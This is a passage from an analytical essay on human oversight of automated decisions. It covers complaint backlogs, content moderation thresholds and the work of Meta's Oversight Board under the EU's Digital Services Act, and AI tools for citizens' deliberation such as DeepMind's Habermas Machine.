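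*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) draws a related distinction using computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. In some systems, the program finishes its work and then sends a person one question, and the answer becomes the result. In others, the program can send many questions and use each answer in its later steps. An official who can only approve or reject a finished recommendation is working in the first kind of system. Letting him request a missing document and have the program reassess the claim moves the system towards the second kind, though it may then be harder to tell whether he or the program was responsible for a mistake.

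The committee's broader proposals would address some difficulties with Huq's argument. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants organisations to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people, and to obtain approval before using high-risk systems. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments.

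### Complaints that take a minute to write

Language models also put pressure on reviewers' time by making complaints easier to write. A model can turn a few angry sentences into a formal complaint, with headings and legal references, in about a minute. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that these models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

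Even a modest increase in complaints creates a growing backlog if a body has no spare capacity. Suppose an ombudsman receives 1,000 complaints a month and can decide 1,000. If complaints rise by 20% and the staff does not grow, the backlog grows by 200 a month. After a year it reaches 2,400, and a new complaint waits about 2.4 months before anyone opens the file. After two years the wait is 4.8 months. If complaints also become longer, or cite cases that an AI model invented and staff have to look up, the ombudsman decides fewer than 1,000 a month and the backlog grows faster.

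Some of the extra complaints will be justified. Few people appeal a false debt or a wrong refusal, often because they can't face the forms, and a model that helps them write makes that easier. More appeals also make a faulty rule easier to notice, if somebody compares them. If 300 of the month's 1,200 complaints concern the same formula, the ombudsman could investigate the formula once and apply the finding to all 300. At the ordinary rate, this would free almost a third of the month's capacity, less the time the investigation takes.

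Software is good at sorting complaints in this way, and overloaded bodies will want to use it for more. An official may then read a program's summary of a complaint that another program wrote about a third program's decision. Laux's principle of transparency would require the ombudsman to tell complainants about the summary. The official would still have to read some of the original complaints, because no one can tell from a summary alone whether it leaves out an unusual fact.

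## 2018 to 2026: automated content moderation and its appeal bodies

Social media platforms receive far more complaints than any ombudsman does. In 2018 Facebook began letting users appeal against the removal of individual posts, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed an independent body for the hardest cases. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed against 165 million decisions over two years, or about 226,000 a day, and that platforms reversed 30% of those decisions. Companies make most of the important choices earlier, when they decide for millions of posts at once how likely a violation must be before their software removes a post.

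### How a platform moderates a post

When someone uploads a photo, the platform usually starts by comparing it with images it has already banned. A program computes a hash, a string of digits that acts as a fingerprint, and looks for a match in a bank of hashes. Matching is fast and works well on copies, so platforms rely on it for child abuse images and terrorist videos. But it ignores context, so a journalist's copy of a video matches as well as a terrorist's. One mistaken entry in the bank can also remove thousands of harmless posts.

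The platform checks new material with a classifier, a program that has learned from posts people labelled as breaking or not breaking a rule. The classifier scores each post on how likely it is to break that rule. The software removes posts that score above one threshold and leaves up those that score below a second, lower one. Posts in between go into a queue for human moderators, along with many that users report. The platform also decides which posts the moderators review first, for instance those spreading fastest.

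Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds its newest moderation tools on large language models, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). A company can give such a model its written rule along with the post. It could then change its policy by editing a paragraph, whereas a classifier might need thousands of newly labelled examples. That would make it easier to act on the results of a public debate, though a small change in wording might also alter decisions nobody meant to change.

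A user whose post is removed can ask the platform to review the decision and can sometimes then appeal to an outside body. Users rarely appeal against milder measures, such as showing a post to fewer people, because they may never find out about them.

### What moving a threshold does

Engineers describe a moderation program by its precision, the share of removed posts that broke a rule, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it removed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the rates that platforms reported to the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%.

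Suppose people publish a million posts in a day and 10,000 of them break a rule. At Facebook's rates, the program removes 5,200 harmful posts. It also removes 217 acceptable ones, because 5,200 is 96% of 5,417. An engineer then lowers the threshold, which in this example raises recall to 80% and cuts precision to 67%:

| Setting | Harmful posts removed | Harmful posts missed | Acceptable posts removed | Correct decisions |
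|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's reported rates | 5,200 | 4,800 | 217 | 99.5% |
| Lower threshold | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 99.4% |
| Remove nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 99.0% |

The lower threshold catches 2,800 more harmful posts and removes 3,783 more acceptable ones, about 1.35 for each extra catch. It is an improvement only if

harm of one missed post ÷ harm of one wrongful removal > 1.35

Most people would probably accept that exchange for videos that recruit terrorists and refuse it for rude jokes. Testing the software cannot determine the acceptable ratio, because it depends on how much people value free speech and safety. Yet the engineer can make the change without altering the published rules, so users might notice only that more posts were disappearing.

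The last column of the table shows why accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, but it could still have missed almost half of all harmful posts if such posts were rare enough. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also makes errors look rare by comparing them with everything people posted. It states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. With 200 billion items, that ceiling would still allow about 2.2 million wrongful removals a day.

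### Counting the decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a company to give users a statement of reasons whenever it restricts their content. Online platforms must also send each statement to a public database, an arrangement that Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call "automated transparency". In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion statements from the preceding 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

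Most of these decisions do not concern speech, political or otherwise. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* reports that a few marketplaces account for most of the total, and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day.

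Even that figure is shaky. The Commission introduced a common format for platforms' periodic reports, partly so that researchers could check them against the database. Trujillo and colleagues did this for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service:

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
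| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The two columns should agree. The automated share is no more reliable. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta's reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost immediately after the content was published. YouTube's reported recall for ordinary videos and comments was 0.15%, so low that YouTube probably measured something different from the other companies.

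The database is still useful as a rough guide to scale, and it has let outsiders discover these contradictions. But it records only what a platform did to posts, not the posts themselves, so a researcher can count the platform's decisions but cannot tell whether any of them was right.

### The Oversight Board's reach

Meta's Oversight Board, whose members include academics and journalists, began work in 2020. It picks cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. Dawn explains that the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up bind the company, but its recommendations on Meta's rules do not. Meta funds the Board.

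The Board decided just over 50 cases in 2023. Facebook and Instagram together sent the EU database 237 million statements in the second half of 2025, a rate of about 474 million a year. If the Board still decides 50 cases a year, its coverage is

50 ÷ 474,000,000 ≈ 0.00001%

or roughly one decision in 9.5 million. The true figure is lower, because the Board serves the whole world and some of its cases concern posts that Meta left up. At 50 a year, it would need six years to read the 299 files that can reveal an error rate of 1%, and those files would have to come from a random draw, whereas the Board chooses cases for their importance.

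When the Board opened, its rules allowed 90 days for an ordinary case. It now also has an expedited procedure for urgent cases, with a 30-day limit. Its best-known case took longer than either limit, with a ruling 118 days after Facebook suspended Donald Trump on 7 January 2021. The Board upheld the suspension but told Facebook it could not be indefinite, and Facebook then set it at two years.

The recommendations can change the rules, so they matter more than the coverage figure suggests. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) credits the Board with clearer notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a formal government report. It is hard to say how much of the Board's advice Meta has followed. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and lists 74% of them, about 235, as implemented, being implemented or described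 by Meta as work it already did. Meta prefers to measure the share it has promised to implement or to explore implementing, which is 80% of 326 recommendations.

These totals can include recommendations that were only partly implemented. In an appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as closed to further updates. One of the 21 concerns a data library for researchers. The Board had wanted a survey in which at least 75% of users said they could do public-interest research with it. Meta describes improvements and conversations with users but gives no survey result, and it calls the recommendation "partially implemented".

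### The Board on automation, and its position in 2026

The Board criticised automation in one of its first rulings, in January 2021. Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because its photos showed nipples, although the rules allowed such photos when they were meant to raise awareness. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when software had made a decision, and let them appeal to a person.

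Almost six years later, the Oversight Board (2026) made a similar complaint in a statement on election integrity. It objected that Meta had removed an Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. Meta had also wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that the company blamed technical glitches.

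Under Meta's cross-check programme, a person reviews a decision against an important account before it takes effect. The Board asked why No Kings was not in the programme. Such early review suits elections, because an appeal that takes 90 days may end after the campaign does. But the programme protects only the accounts Meta has listed, so a new protest group is likely to be left out just as it becomes important.

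The Board's remit has grown. Meta let it examine account bans for the first time, and in June 2026 the Board found that the process raised "serious questions" about fair treatment, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The October statement also repeated a request, made after Brazil's 2022 election, for public measures of how well Meta protects elections. Meta publishes how many accounts it removes, but the Board is still waiting for figures on how often those removals are mistaken.

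### January 2025 and the last word

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would also set a much higher confidence threshold for its software to remove a post, and that the software would search on its own only for serious violations such as terrorism and fraud. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg described the change as a trade-off in which Meta would miss more harmful material but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

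This was unusually frank, and there were reasons for the change. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had roughly halved by the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent content on Facebook had become slightly more common, which is about what a higher threshold should produce. Later that year, Meta reported precision of 96% to 97%, which would also be an improvement on Kaplan's estimate if the company measured both the same way.

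But Meta decided where to set the balance and announced the policy without first consulting the Board. It has asked groups of users for advice on other subjects in what it calls community forums. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticised the changes and urged Meta to assess their possible harm, as giga.law's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* reports. The Board could not suspend the changes. It can order Meta to restore a single post but has no power over the threshold used to remove it.

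Meta did consult the Board before extending Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that replaced the US fact-checkers. The Board agreed in November 2025 to advise on the expansion. FinanzNachrichten's *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Meta was planning a test in 16 Latin American countries, and that the Board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks. The Board can thus influence a change of policy when Meta consults it, but the events of January 2025 show that it can do little otherwise.

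### Douek's case against the courtroom model

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that bodies like Meta's Oversight Board follow the wrong model. Most people who debate moderation picture a court, in which someone applies a rule to a post and the loser appeals. Douek objects that platforms make their most consequential choices earlier, and for all users at once, when they set thresholds, rank the queue or decide how many moderators to hire for each language. An appeal covers only one person's result. The people who appeal are also an unrepresentative group, and correcting their cases can make a company look accountable without fixing the cause of the errors.

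Douek therefore wanted regulators to look at how companies organise moderation. She proposed that staff who enforce the rules work separately from those who lobby governments or pursue growth. Companies would publish yearly plans and report on whether they followed them, and related complaints would be examined together.

One of the Board's cases from the same year supports this argument. Someone at Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and matching software then removed copies wherever it found them. The Board learned that 98% of the 215 people who appealed had won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. As with Robodebt, reviewers corrected individual decisions, but the program kept making the same mistake.

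The usual reply is that people are owed reasons as individuals. If a platform removes a woman's post about breast cancer, it does not help her to hear that the error rate fell last quarter. Abiri argues that even a correct decision looks arbitrary without an intelligible explanation. That applies to her too, and more strongly if the decision was wrong. In the worked example, an auditor might reasonably approve of the higher threshold, but 217 people a day would still lose acceptable posts.

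Oversight of systems also needs individual complaints as evidence. An audit of overall accuracy would probably not have found one cartoon among billions of posts, but 215 appeals pointed to it. Douek's criticism is right about what Meta did with those appeals. A platform could suspend any entry in a hash bank once, say, ten of the first 20 appeals against it had succeeded. Under that rule, Meta would almost certainly have suspended the cartoon's entry after the twentieth appeal, and it could also have restored the posts of people who had not appealed.

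### The European design

The DSA combines both approaches. A user whose post is removed can complain to the platform free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. The user can then go to court or to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess each year the risks their systems pose to society, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. These duties resemble Teubner's reflexive law.

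Like the other laws on human review, the ban on purely automated appeals does not set a minimum time for each review. If each reviewer carefully handled 50 appeals a day, the 226,000 daily appeals would require about 4,500 reviewers across all platforms, which companies of this size could afford. As with the Robodebt appeals, the 30% success rate does not measure the overall error rate, but it shows that appealing is often worthwhile.

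The outside bodies have had more trouble. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms and made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. In 7,378 decisions, or 72%, the platform never sent the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Where its staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

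A default decision is only a weak win for the user, because the centre's decisions do not bind platforms and the centre gets no consistent information on whether they comply. Suspended users fared worst. More than 5,000 of them brought disputes that the centre could accept, but it could review fewer than 150 because platforms did not send enough material for the rest.

The centre disagreed with platforms in 1,006 (70%) of 1,433 disputes about alleged hate speech that the platforms had left up. Users chose which posts to dispute, so a regulator would need a random sample of reported posts to find out how common such errors are.

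Results from the system-level duties are harder to measure. Companies pay their own auditors, a dependence that Laux's rotating mandates were meant to reduce. Trujillo and colleagues describe substantial barriers to researchers' access, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

The European design also leaves most of the rules to the companies. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a platform followed its own policies. If a company starts to permit a legal insult that it used to forbid, a user who objects will lose an appeal that she would have won under the old policy.

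### Replacing the moderators

Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take over much of the work of the outside firms that supply its moderators. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

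By June, AI was doing half of Meta's review tasks, and the company aimed for 90% by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the target applies to specific formats. TikTok is also replacing moderators with AI, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at the two companies have affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain.

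Meta employees told the Guardian in November that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and that the software missed nuance, especially outside English. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anybody who could help, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Part of that rise may come from more people reporting takedowns to the group.

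*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's point that critics also objected to human moderation, because moderators had to look at the worst material all day and were traumatised by it. Meta responded to its employees' concerns by citing a test in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

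Both sides could be right, because mistakes can fall overall while rising for some users. Suppose human moderators made 1,000 mistakes, 800 on posts in English and 200 on posts in other languages. If AI made 640 mistakes in English and 230 in other languages, the total would fall by 13% to 870, but speakers of the other languages would face 15% more mistakes. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing its test results for each language.

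Anyone assessing moderation errors would need to know who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta has begun using AI to estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms. If the model that removes posts and the model that checks the results both misclassify the same Brazilian slang, those errors will not appear in Meta's figures.

People who have not seen the software's answer could check this with modest effort. Reviewing about 3,000 random decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages would probably expose an error rate of 0.1%. At two minutes each, the 72,000 decisions would take 2,400 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work. Native speakers of each language would have to share the work, and somebody other than Meta should draw the sample.

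## 2023 to 2026: citizens' panels and AI tools for faster deliberation

A platform could set its removal threshold by asking a random group of users, rather than its engineers, how many harmless posts it may take down to catch one more harmful one. Governments have put hard questions to such groups for decades. Political scientists call them mini-publics, and they practice rule-level deliberation. Their main weakness as a check on automated institutions is that they take a long time to change anything. Since 2023, AI companies have tried similar panels on their own products, and researchers have built tools that use language models to speed up the discussion.

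### From first meeting to new law

A citizens' assembly is a group of people drawn by lot to write recommendations. Organisers adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Members hear experts, argue in small groups and vote on proposals. In a 2020 OECD survey, the average assembly had about 90 members, who met for about 19 days spread over most of a year. France budgeted about €5.4 million for its climate convention of 150 citizens, which began in 2019.

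The recommendations then need time to take effect. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 citizens chaired by a judge, began discussing the constitutional ban on abortion in November 2016 and in April 2017 recommended ending it. A parliamentary committee studied the proposal, voters approved the change in May 2018, and the new law took effect in January 2019. The process took about 25 months, including five for the assembly's meetings. Under the delay condition from control theory, a check that takes 25 months can contain a growing problem only if the problem takes more than about 17 months to double. The 25 months also exclude the time between 1983, when the ban was adopted, and the assembly's first discussions.

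Deliberation about an algorithm can take even longer. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped rewrite the formula that allocates donated kidneys. The new formula weighs ten variables and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

A deliberative poll is quicker than a citizens' assembly because it produces no proposals. The political scientist James Fishkin introduced the method in the 1990s to find out what people would think about an issue if they could consider it under good conditions. Organisers survey a random sample, send them balanced briefing material, and divide them into small groups, each with a moderator who expresses no opinions. The groups discuss the issue and question experts, without having to reach agreement, and then everyone answers the survey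 again. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that such polls only survey citizens' thoughts, whereas assemblies do the harder work of writing proposals together.

A poll typically involves 200 to 500 people and used to require them to gather in one place for a weekend. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform that had hosted more than 30,000 people by 2025, in sessions that can be as short as two hours. Its software manages the queue of speakers and privately encourages quiet participants to speak. In a randomised trial in Finland, people's opinions shifted by similar amounts whether they met with a human moderator, in person or by ordinary video chat, or used this platform without one. The platform has not reproduced the companionship that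 forms over coffee and meals.

Going online also makes panels much cheaper. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) estimates that an online experiment with 750 people would cost $11,000 to $15,000. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such panels remain one-off experiments because of unclear mandates as well as cost. A government that has made no commitments can still ignore a panel, even if the panel is cheap.

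### Panels on the rules for AI

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all asked members of the public how AI systems should behave:

| Project | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How should AI chatbots advise people and interact with them? | Chatbots may use past conversations and seem human, as long as users know |
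| Meta's community forum, 2024 | About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How personal and proactive should AI agents be? | Personalisation is acceptable if users understand and control it |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What rules should a chatbot follow? | A public list of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own |
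| OpenAI's democratic inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each with $100,000 | How could the public help to set rules for AI? | Ten prototype methods |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of several answers should a model give? | Broad agreement with OpenAI's written rules, and some revisions to them |

None of these companies had to act on the results they asked for. Meta ran its forums with Stanford as deliberative polls and kept the right to decide what to do with the answers. OpenAI set up a team to continue the work its grants had funded, and later chose which suggestions from its survey to adopt.

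Anthropic went furthest technically. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, it asked participants to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers selected statements with support across different groups of voters, merged similar ones, and trained a model on the result. The new model did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic used the model for research and did not release it as a product. But in 2024 the company added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

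The participants voted on statements but could not reply to them, so they exchanged few reasons. Reber describes many civic platforms as "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools", a description that fits this experiment. The experiment still showed that a company can turn public preferences into a working model within months. No company has yet given a panel on AI rules even the limited power that Meta's Oversight Board has over individual posts.

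### How the Habermas Machine works

Anthropic's participants had no way to work out a position together. Google DeepMind built a system for this purpose and named it after Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. A discussion of one question took about 15 minutes:

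1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The program treats the predicted rankings as votes and holds a simulated election. Members see the leading drafts and rank them for themselves.
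5. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system then drafts revised statements from the criticisms, the original opinions and the first winner.
6. Members rank the revisions and choose between the best one and the first winner.

Group members never speak to one another. The system acts as a caucus mediator, who meets each side separately and then proposes something they might all accept.

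To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators' statements did not go through a round of criticism, so the comparison did not test how well a person would revise.

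Criticism improved the statements. In a separate test with 50 groups, everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine wrote some of the revised statements without seeing the criticisms. Participants ranked the revised statements higher when the machine had taken their criticisms into account. Minorities, who made up 29% of members on average, also gained influence, with their weight rising from 29% in the first statements to 36% in the revised ones.

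Groups also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured this as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, which rose by about eight percentage points. In a group of five where everybody takes a side, one person switching from the minority to the majority changes this figure by 40 points, so the rise amounts to about one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. It rose by a similar amount in the rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that private mediation helps whether a person or an AI writes the draft.

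Researchers also used the machine to run a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample of 200 people that resembled the UK population. Participants discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on about five of them. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, which take up much of the time in a real one.

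### What later studies found

AI has been less successful as a live facilitator. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide a real donation budget among charities, with five minutes to discuss each decision. Facilitation by a language model did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred it, mostly because it seemed more inclusive, although neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation.

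The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. A shift of that size would move €550,000 in a city budget of €10 million. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the software influenced the result, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether the software is neutral. Parisi and colleagues did not test the Habermas Machine, and they rewarded every group for agreeing, which may have left the facilitators little to add. They also did not compare the software with human facilitators.

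Using AI before a discussion looks more promising. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that the distance between a group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points when members first thought through the issue with an AI guide, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in two comparison conditions. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, so the guide does not seem to have pushed people towards one side.

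An argument's influence also depends on who people think is making it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the junior members felt less isolated. When it relayed the junior members' private views in its own words, it protected them from blame, but the seniors discounted the views as machine output.

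AI tools may deter some people from taking part. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents were less willing to join a deliberation supported by AI than one run by people, and expected it to be worse. Most had probably never tried AI-supported deliberation, and participants in DeepMind's experiments mostly liked the process. But if sceptics refuse to join a panel, it will misrepresent the public on questions about AI.

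### Whether agreement is the right target

The system is named after Habermas, but several philosophers think it does not fit his theory. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how it affects people's practical autonomy. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas never wanted deliberation designed to end in consensus. People deliberate by answering one another's reasons, and a program that searches for the text they are most likely to endorse may bypass that exchange.

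Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two do not. All five might endorse a statement that young people's views matter and schools should teach more about politics. That statement would score well, but it wouldn't settle whether to lower the voting age. Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 article that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

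They reply that common ground can include a clear account of what people still dispute, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that one could prompt the machine to highlight disagreement. This would often be more useful for oversight. A regulator setting a removal threshold needs to know that users disagree about the value of rude jokes, and a statement praising both safety and free speech would hide that.

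The experiment on criticism also counts partly against Volpe. If participants had only wanted pleasant wording, whether the machine read their objections should have made little difference. But nobody had to answer an objection, and a member who changed sides could not ask other members why they held their views.

### The choices inside the machine

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design reflects a narrow view of democracy because it overrates agreement, keeps participation private, and limits people to writing and rating opinions. A language model also generated the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. In a real assembly, whoever chooses the questions has much of the power. A campaigner might want to ask whether a welfare agency should use a scoring program at all, while the agency asks only how strict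 the program should be.

The rule for counting votes is another such choice. Suppose the second model predicts how strongly five members would endorse two drafts, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Draft | Predicted endorsement | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 29 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 24 | 4 |

Draft A wins if the program maximises total endorsement, and it also wins a ranked election, because four of the five prefer it. Draft B wins if the program protects the least satisfied member. The 2022 version of the system let researchers compare rules based on totals with rules based on the worst-off member, and the 2024 version used a ranked election. No technical test can establish which rule is right. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in having a rule that people can see and change. That is a fair reply if the public chooses the rule, but so far engineers have made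 that decision.

If the second model interprets non-standard English less accurately than fluent writing, it will get some members' simulated votes wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions so that they can correct them.

Some critics object to the whole search for efficiency. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, fear that treating AI as a solution takes the politics out of deliberation. Ohren and colleagues recommend "meaningful frictions", interruptions that make people question what the software has produced, and tried them in four European workshops in 2024. The interruptions would add hours to a process that now takes many months, which seems an acceptable delay.

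### Opinions that nobody holds

Software can also produce the opinions that go into a consultation. Feofanov (2026), in *The Synthetic Public*, warns that automated accounts and simulated voters could replace citizens as the source of political opinion. The argument is broad and rests on little data, but it has a precedent that predates modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

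An open consultation is easy to distort. If 400 of 1,000 real comments support a proposal and somebody adds 1,000 fake ones in favour, support appears to rise from 40% to 70%. Even an accurate AI summary of the comments would then report a false majority. A panel drawn by lot is much harder to fill with fake participants, because the organisers invite particular people and can check who turns up. This is a good reason to keep panels small and random even when software could process a million comments.

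People may also want AI agents to speak for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and then takes part in deliberations when the user is absent. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words. The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, and similar wording does not prove that an agent misrepresented anyone. But longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the model's own tendencies influenced them.

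*The Deliberative Deficit (2026)* offers similar evidence. Before language models deliberated among themselves, their positions were only about a third as far apart as people's. A simulated panel could therefore miss the disagreement that an overseer most needs to hear about. Habermolt lets users correct what their agents wrote and sends a weekly email about one action that may need checking, so human oversight is again limited by how much people have time to read.

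### Checking the summary

An AI summary of public opinion is another automated output that somebody has to oversee. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it is already hard to judge a statement based on 1,000 opinions, because some of the views in it might be invented. Opinions in their 2024 experiments averaged 65 words, so one person reading 250 words a minute could read 1,000 of them in a little over four hours. Reading 50,000 would take more than five weeks of full-time work.

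One remedy is to summarise in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these into ten cluster statements, and then combine those. Each resident could check their table's statement against its ten short opinions in about three minutes. But if one person at every table holds the same unusual view, and each table's statement leaves it out as a minority of one, a view that 100 people share disappears at the first stage. Nobody could find it by checking the later statements, so somebody would also have to compare opinions across tables.

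Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it and testing the link by removing those contributions and generating the statement again. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, with a higher limit for under-represented groups. Zaghouani estimates that human facilitators would need 30 minutes to review the results for 500 participants and four hours for 5,000. Nobody has yet tested the system, and these estimates assume few challenges. If only 100 of the 5,000 participants challenged one clause each, four hours would allow 2.4 minutes per challenge. If all 5,000 challenged three clauses each, spending 2.4 minutes on every challenge would take 600 hours.

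### Which delays the tools shorten

| Stage | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|
| Learning what the institution did | Almost none, unless the institution releases its data |
| Getting a mandate | None |
| Collecting views | Hours online instead of weekends of travel |
| Drafting a statement | Seconds instead of minutes for a small group, and a much larger saving for hundreds of people |
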